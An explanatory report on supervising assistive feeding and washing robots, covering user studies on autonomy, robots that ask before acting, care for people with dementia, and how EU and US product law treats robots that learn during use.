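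An automatic stop has to handle unexpected force, a sudden swing of the arm, a failed sensor, a lost connection and almost anything that happens in the last few centimetres before the face. The care recipient can also cause such an event. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) presents a method of limiting a robot's motion to prevent the involuntary movements that people may make near it. The method prevented these movements in five of six cases. A lifting machine may have to respond automatically by holding the person steady until a carer decides whether to lower them or carry on.

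These requirements are the same for all the designs, but the automatic limits matter more for a trained policy because its supervisor has less warning of what it will do.

### How much control people want

Supervision takes effort, and some care recipients may prefer a robot that needs less of it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with ten people with motor impairments, aged 28 to 57. In the mode that gave the robot the least autonomy, the user chose how the fork entered the fruit, how the robot presented the bite and when it approached. In each of three other modes, the robot made one of these choices. The researchers also staged some errors to see how people would react.

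Participants showed no significant preference for either more or less autonomy. Taking over a single choice did not noticeably reduce the effort, and people tended to like the robot less when it made mistakes. Another eight people, who only watched videos, showed a similar pattern. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The six people with more severe impairments rated autonomy significantly higher than the other four did. One of them said, "I want one command and then I want the robot to decide everything else", though he still wanted to control the speed. This is understandable, because each extra choice takes more effort with a head switch. Another participant, who owned a robot arm without autonomous features, said that he would need about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth by teleoperation. A trial in the study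 took a minute and a half.

On average, participants would tolerate errors in picking up food about 30% of the time and errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. These figures cover missed or awkward bites, not injuries. None noticed a staged error in which the robot waited five seconds too long after they opened their mouths. A supervisor may therefore overlook a fault that looks like ordinary slowness.

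Other research also finds that preferences depend on the task. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) reports that disabled users of a robot arm chose manual control although it took more effort, and that errors sharply reduced their satisfaction when the robot acted by itself but hardly at all when they were in control. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites earlier work in which people preferred more help with difficult tasks, even though it gave them less control. A single setting would therefore suit many users badly.

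### Questions before the arm moves

One participant in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggested a compromise, in which the robot would work alone and ask him what to do only after it had failed. Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a robot that asks before it fails. It extends LinUCB, the rule that learns which fork movement suits a food. For the best movement the robot has an estimated success rate u₁ and an allowance for doubt b₁, and for the runner-up it has u₂ and b₂. It calculates

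gap = (u₂ + b₂) − (u₁ − b₁)

The robot calculates how much better its second-ranked movement could be than its first-ranked one if it has underestimated the second and overestimated the first. If this gap exceeds a threshold, the robot asks the person which movement to use. The threshold rises with the predicted burden of another question.

Suppose u₁ is 0.70, b₁ is 0.10, u₂ is 0.55 and b₂ is 0.20. The gap is (0.55 + 0.20) − (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.15. This exceeds a threshold of 0.12, so the robot asks. If more experience halves both allowances, b₁ and b₂, the gap falls to zero and the robot acts alone.

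To predict the burden of answering a robot's questions, the researchers had people answer them online, in some conditions while doing sums or transcribing a video. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists imitating such limitations, and 89 people without any. The first two groups together found the questions slightly but significantly more burdensome than the third group did (0.40 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1).

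Nineteen people then tried the robot with banana, carrot and melon. It usually asked about the banana and handled the rest alone. Its success rate was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and the burden on participants rose 47% less than with a robot that always asked. Only one participant had a mobility limitation, caused by multiple sclerosis, and that person found none of the versions burdensome. Nobody had a distracting task during these tests either.

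Asking people fewer questions can also make the robot less successful. In simulation, when the researchers added the data from disabled people and therapists to their model of how much questions burden people, the robot asked about 67% of foods instead of 87%, and its average success fell from 67% to 50%. The method also assumes that the person knows the right answer, and it cannot help when the robot is confident but wrong. It applies only to picking up food. Its advantage for supervision is that the person can think before the arm moves rather than having to react in a second and a half.

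People can also give instructions before the robot is in use. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot preparing a meal and commented in their own words, by speech or typing. Language models turned remarks such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" into needs, and then into decision trees for three settings: the robot's speed, its distance from the person and how often it announced what it was doing. A tree might, for example, make the robot move slowly when it is approaching the user.

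The University of Pittsburgh team compared free comments with a questionnaire and with choosing between pairs of robot behaviours. The comments took about six minutes and the questionnaire about four. Choosing between pairs would have required 153 comparisons, and participants managed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. So free comments were far less tiring than the comparisons, but for three settings the questionnaire worked nearly as well.

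The greater benefit is that a carer or therapist can read the resulting rules before the robot follows them. Two experts traced all 42 preferences that the models had inferred and found each one correctly represented in the trees. Three occupational therapists judged that the rules matched people's wishes and avoided practical risks. A separate language model checked only whether the trees were well formed, so it would not catch a well-formed rule that was wrong for the person. The robot never ran the finished trees. The participants had nearly perfect scores on a test of communication and thinking, and Shankar and colleagues say their method does not yet reach people who cannot speak or type.

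### People who cannot press, speak or judge the risk

Someone with dementia may not understand what the stop button does, may forget it by the next spoonful, or may press it out of curiosity. None of the studies above tested a robot supervised by someone with dementia.

Consent is difficult for the same reason. A person in the early stages may still be able to decide whether to have the robot, particularly after seeing it work. Later, a relative or legal representative may have to decide, guided by what the person would have wanted. Stegner and Mutlu mention an earlier trial in which older people with cognitive impairments found a home robot useful and enjoyable, while their relatives wanted to set it up and control it. Relatives can set sensible limits, but their wishes may conflict with the person's, as when a daughter wants her father to finish his lunch and he has had enough.

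A relative's agreement cannot cover every mouthful. Closed lips, a turned head or a hand pushing the sponge away are refusals, even from someone who cannot explain them. A written rule could make the robot withdraw at any of these signs, because continuing would be coercive, and call a carer after a second refusal, because giving up could leave the person hungry. The carer might wait, offer something else or talk for a while, and the person might then eat.

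For tasks that involve contact, a carer should be close enough to stop the robot, and automatic limits should handle anything too fast for her to stop. One carer for ten robots would not be enough. Keeping a carer nearby removes much of the saving in labour, though she would have her hands free and, during feeding, could pay more attention to the person.

Software that reads faces may not be a fast or reliable way for these people to give feedback. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), such software detected a robot's errors about six seconds late on average, enough time for an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second to travel 60 centimetres. People also made similar faces when the robot put a pipe in a bin correctly and when it pushed the bin by mistake. Reading the expression of someone with dementia could be even harder, since illness can change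 how a face shows pain.

Such a signal could still be good enough to pause the robot, because a false alarm causes only a short delay. Using it for training is riskier, because a false reading also affects later movements. The absence of a signal is especially misleading. Suppose one way of washing hurts someone in 20 of 100 strokes, and the camera detects a grimace in five of them. Another way hurts in 30 of 100, but the arm hides the face, so the camera detects only two grimaces. A robot that counts every stroke without a detected grimace as a success would score the first way at 95% and the second at 98%, and would learn to prefer the more painful one.

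Leaving these people out of training would also be unfair, because robots would then adapt only to people who can complain clearly. A safer compromise is for the robot to become slower or gentler as soon as the person shows signs of distress, and for a carer who knows the person to review the recordings before anything else changes. The carer should also check that gentler washing still gets the person clean.

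## What the law requires when a robot can change

A carer can review what one robot has learned in one home. Product law governs whether a company may sell a robot that can change, and who pays if the change hurts somebody.

A hypothetical company sells a feeding arm in three versions. The fixed arm moves between stored positions. The frozen arm steers the fork to the mouth with a trained policy that doesn't change after the sale. The learning arm follows programmed paths but learns during use which of seven tested fork movements suits each food. All three have the same force limit and small conventional program that stops the motors when a sensor fails.

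In December 2026 this company has to work with both the old and the new European rules on machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive that does not mention learning machines.

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| New Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
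| AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements still to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

For machinery, the date applies to each unit, not to the model. An arm that the company puts on the market at Christmas falls under the old directive, but an identical one in February falls under the new regulation.

### Machine or medical device

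A feeding arm's legal category depends largely on what the maker says it is for. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for one of several medical purposes, which include compensating for a disability. An arm advertised for people who cannot feed themselves fits that definition, but the same arm is an ordinary machine if it is advertised to anyone who wants both hands free while eating.

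Medical devices fall into risk classes, and a feeding arm probably belongs in class I, the lowest, where makers assess most products themselves. A regulator could argue for class IIa, because one rule puts powered devices that administer substances to the body, such as pumps for tube feeding, in that class. But a feeding arm is not much like a pump, because it holds the fork at the lips and the person takes the food. In class IIa, the arm would need approval from a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a government has authorised.

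The Machinery Regulation and medical device law overlap. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to a risk that a more specific EU law covers, but medical device law applies machinery requirements where they are more specific than its own. The maker of a medical arm therefore still has to consider the rules described below.

### Who checks the learned part

Makers assess most machines themselves, and feeding arms are not on the regulation's list of exceptions. The list does include safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that an outside assessor, called a notified body, must assess these. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, audit the maker's quality system or check each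 unit. If the system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole machine.

The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The program that learns fork movements affects whether the fork picks up a piece of carrot. The force limit and the stopping program protect the person, and neither learns. The company can therefore probably assess the learning arm without a notified body.

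The frozen arm is harder to classify. Its trained policy has a safety function if the company relies on it to slow the arm before it reaches the lips or to withdraw the arm when the person coughs, but not if separate conventional software limits the arm's speed and force near the face.

If the company adds a trained cough detector to the fixed arm, so that the arm backs away when the eater coughs, the fixed arm may then need outside assessment. Oddly, the arm that learns at every meal still does not need it.

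### Whether a frozen policy evolves

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks the term probably includes trained systems that no longer change, because their behaviour came from adaptation during training and can be just as hard to predict. Intertek sells assessments of such systems, so it has an interest in a broad reading.

The wording of the regulation partly supports a narrower reading that excludes frozen policies. It requires makers to assess hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale and arise from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. That evolution happens after the sale, when a frozen policy no longer changes. But the narrower reading would let a company replace a conventional emergency detector with an opaque network without any outside check, provided the network stayed frozen.

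Official guidance has not settled the matter. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, updated in November 2026, the Commission had published four chapters of its guide, but the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding. The Commission's minutes also record concern that existing standards cover the AI requirements only partly. Until suitable standards appear, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to also consider current scientific knowledge to avoid liability. A cautious maker of a cough detector whose model is frozen would have it assessed by a notified body.

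### Limits on what the arm may learn

Some of the regulation's requirements apply even when the maker assesses the arm alone. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

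The learning arm can meet these requirements fairly easily because it only lifts food from a plate, it uses only the seven movements that the company tested, and a menu option can restore its first-day preferences. A robot that generated its own movements would be much harder to assess.

Makers must also reduce monitoring that demands long concentration, so a company that tells carers to watch every bite without a break has a design problem. Where relevant, machines intended to evolve and work with some autonomy must communicate what they are going to do and why. The learning arm could easily report which fork movement it has chosen and why, but this would be much harder with the frozen arm's trained policy.

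Every version needs a way to stop, and an emergency stop must work quickly without creating new risks. It may back up other protection but not replace it. The regulation also requires protective devices that keep people from reaching moving parts. No feeding arm can meet that requirement literally, but the regulation allows makers to come as close to an objective as the state of the art permits. It also requires protection against dangerous contact to suit machines that interact with people. In a feeding arm, much of this protection has to come from the force limit.

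Finally, the arm must identify its safety software and record any changes to it. Logs of the versions that the company uploads must cover the five years after each upload. For software-based safety functions in self-evolving systems, the machine must record data on the decisions those functions make and keep the data for a year. A planned update is not a "substantial modification" of the machine, but a home-made policy installed by a care home's technician is one if it creates a new hazard and requires extra protective devices. The person responsible for the modification then takes on the duties of a manufacturer.

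### What remains of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) treats AI in a physical product as high-risk only if the AI is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment. Makers of high-risk AI must manage its risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and test for accuracy. If the system keeps learning, they must also guard against feedback loops, in which it learns from its own biased outputs.

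The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, machinery was the only one of twelve sectors treated this way.

Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, and its high-risk duties apply to them from the same date. The Commission must specify by August 2027 which of those duties it will limit because product law already gives equivalent protection. None of these duties would apply to a class I medical feeding arm, even if it learned during use, because nobody outside the company has to assess it.

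In class IIa the answer would depend on whether the learned part is a safety component. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health or safety. The fork-movement learner is a borderline case. Picking up more carrot is better performance, but a stab while the eater's hand is near the plate could injure someone. If separate software blocks any stab near a hand, the company has a better case for leaving the learner outside the high-risk rules.

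A learning robot that falls under the AI Act may still learn. Changes that the maker specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

The transition rules are less favourable to change. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the cut-off date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design. The company could therefore sell an old frozen policy for years, while a safer, retrained one might have to meet every duty. It is unclear whether the learning arm's "design" means its learning rule, which never changes, or the preferences it has learned, which change at every meal.

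### An injury months after the sale

Suppose the learning arm picked up melon with a vertical stab in January. By April it has switched to a tilted movement that leaves a tine sticking out beyond the fruit, and the tine cuts the eater's gum.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were not careless. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put a robot on the market. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, which expressly includes machine-learning algorithms according to the directive's introductory text. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning.

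If a carer had mistrained the robot by repeatedly reporting failed bites as successes, the company would still owe the injured eater full compensation, provided the arm was defective. A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, although the company might recover some of the money from the carer under national law. The company could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may exclude this defence.

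The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. An expert can test the frozen arm by running the same policy again on similar images, but for the learning arm, somebody first has to reconstruct what it had learned by that day in April. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person shows that a defect is likely.

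The logs required by machinery law may not help much in a lawsuit, because they must cover only decisions about safety functions, not the choice of a fork movement, and must be kept for only one year. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A sensible company would therefore keep older versions of the learning software for much longer than machinery law requires.

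The manufacturer of a fixed arm also risks liability under this directive. If an eater predictably slumps in the chair and the spoon still goes to the stored point, a court could find that the program was defective when the arm was sold. A manufacturer may also be liable if it fails to supply an update the product needs to stay safe.

### American approval in advance

In the United States, the FDA puts eating aids in its lowest-risk class. Its rule for "daily activity assist devices" (section 890.5050 of the federal device regulations) covers adapted utensils and similar aids for dressing, grooming, eating and transfers, and allows companies to sell them without prior review. Companies must still register, label the product properly and report serious injuries. The fixed arm plausibly fits this category, although "modified adaptor or utensil", the rule's wording, is a loose description of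 a motorised arm.

A device loses the exemption if it has a different intended use from others of its type or relies on a different fundamental technology. One of the FDA's examples is a surgical instrument that cuts with a laser instead of a blade, but none of its examples involves learned software. The company could argue that learning is only another way to control the same motors, while the FDA might answer that it makes the arm a different kind of device. Without the exemption, the company must show that its arm is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, or ask the FDA to classify it as a new type.

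Since a change in the law in 2022, a maker that needs FDA approval for a device can submit a predetermined change control plan with it. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission. Makers of exempt devices can't use this route because they have no submission to attach a plan to.

Under the FDA's final guidance on plans for changing AI devices, issued in December 2024, the maker describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes should be few and specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan can include automatic changes and changes that differ from one device to another.

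For the learning arm, the first part might draw these lines:

| Change | Covered by the plan? |
|---|---|
| One robot comes to prefer a different one of the seven movements for a food | Yes, automatically |
| The company sends all robots better starting preferences for 20 common foods | Yes, after a laboratory test with a stated pass mark |
| An eighth fork movement | Not under this plan; it would need its own safety tests |
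| A higher force limit or faster approach near the face | No |
| Use by people who choke easily, if the approval excluded them | No, because this is a new use |

The plan would also fix α and λ, the two numbers that determine how readily the robot experiments. Otherwise the company could make the robot experiment more readily without adding any movements.

In the second part, the company would have to specify which attempts the robot can learn from. The robot might ignore any attempt in which the camera or force sensor failed its self-check. If all seven movements suddenly started failing, the cause would more likely be a bent fork or a loose bolt than the food, so learning should stop until someone inspected the arm.

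The plan also needs a rule for undoing changes that make the robot worse. For example, the robot could return to its starting preference for a food if it picked up no more than 12 of the last 20 pieces. If its true success rate were still 80%, chance alone would trigger the rule in about 3% of checks. If the rate had fallen to 50%, the rule would detect the decline in 87% of checks. A full check would take two days for someone who ate ten pieces of melon a day.

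This rule detects missed food but not injuries, which are far too rare to show up in 20 bites. Before selling the robot, the company must have evidence that each movement is safe, including when hands are near the plate. In the third part, the company would weigh the remaining dangers against the benefit of fewer failed bites and explain which programmed limits stay in force whatever the robot learns. A change outside the plan might need a new submission, as it would without a plan, because retraining can invalidate earlier test results.

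### What ISO 13482 covers

Laws leave much of the engineering detail to standards. ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including servant robots that move around a home, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. It excludes medical devices, so it suits the general-purpose version of the arm better than the version for disabled people. The medical standard IEC 80601-2-78, which covers robots that compensate for impaired movement, fits the version for disabled people more closely.

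The 2014 standard covers hazards such as moving parts, instability, contact with people and wrong decisions by the robot. Makers should first design the hazard out, then add protection, and only then rely on warnings. The standard also covers emergency and protective stops, limits on speed, force and working space, and how reliable the controls behind them must be. It sets no single force that is safe for every person and task, so the company would have to justify its figure of 1 newton near the face in its own risk assessment.

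The standard covers trained policies because it requires makers to ensure that wrong autonomous decisions do not create an unacceptable risk. But it gives no procedure for retesting a policy after retraining, or for deciding how much a robot's behavior may change as it learns.

ISO has been revising the standard for years. National standards bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024, and in June 2026 the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval. According to its summary, the new edition considers physical contact between people and robots and adds material on the reliability of safety controls. The summary does not mention learning. A catalogue entry for the draft shows that the revision again excludes medical uses.

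### Protection or obstacle

Supporters of strict rules can argue that testing proves little about a robot that keeps changing, and that some users cannot complain or pull away. Opponents can reply that users also lose something if their robot arm never improves. Under liability law, a single cut from a newly learned movement would probably count as an injury, but missed bites would not. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep the controller fixed, even when learning would help most users eat better.

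European machinery law does not, however, forbid a robot to learn on the job, and the imagined learning robot can probably be sold without outside assessment because it never controls the protection around the face. The FDA has a procedure for approving a learning robot's changes in advance. Obi and Neater Eater run stored motions, so they are not evidence of how well these routes would work for a robot that learns.

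The requirements are stricter for learned safety functions, such as the cough detector. An independent check could delay a device that people with swallowing problems badly need, but it seems justified because learned failure detectors still miss many failures, and a carer who trusted one might leave the room.

Much of the public argument has been over which law should contain the rules. *AI omnibus* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for applying AI requirements through the existing law for each type of product. *AI Omnibus deal*, from the digital rights network EDRi, criticises the deal as a rollback of safeguards and objects to moving machinery away from the AI Act's general rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

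That will be true only if the Commission delivers the new requirements on time. Training data are a particular concern for care, because most of the people who have tested dressing and washing robots were young and healthy. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to use data that represent the intended users well enough, but the current safety requirements for machinery have no comparable rule. Until 2028, a company could train a frozen policy mainly on students' movements and sell it for use with frail people, as long as its risk assessment showed that the arm was safe for them.

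The exemption for unchanged models is harder to defend because it gives companies a reason to keep selling an old control policy when they have a better one. This doesn't protect people who fear change or people who need it.
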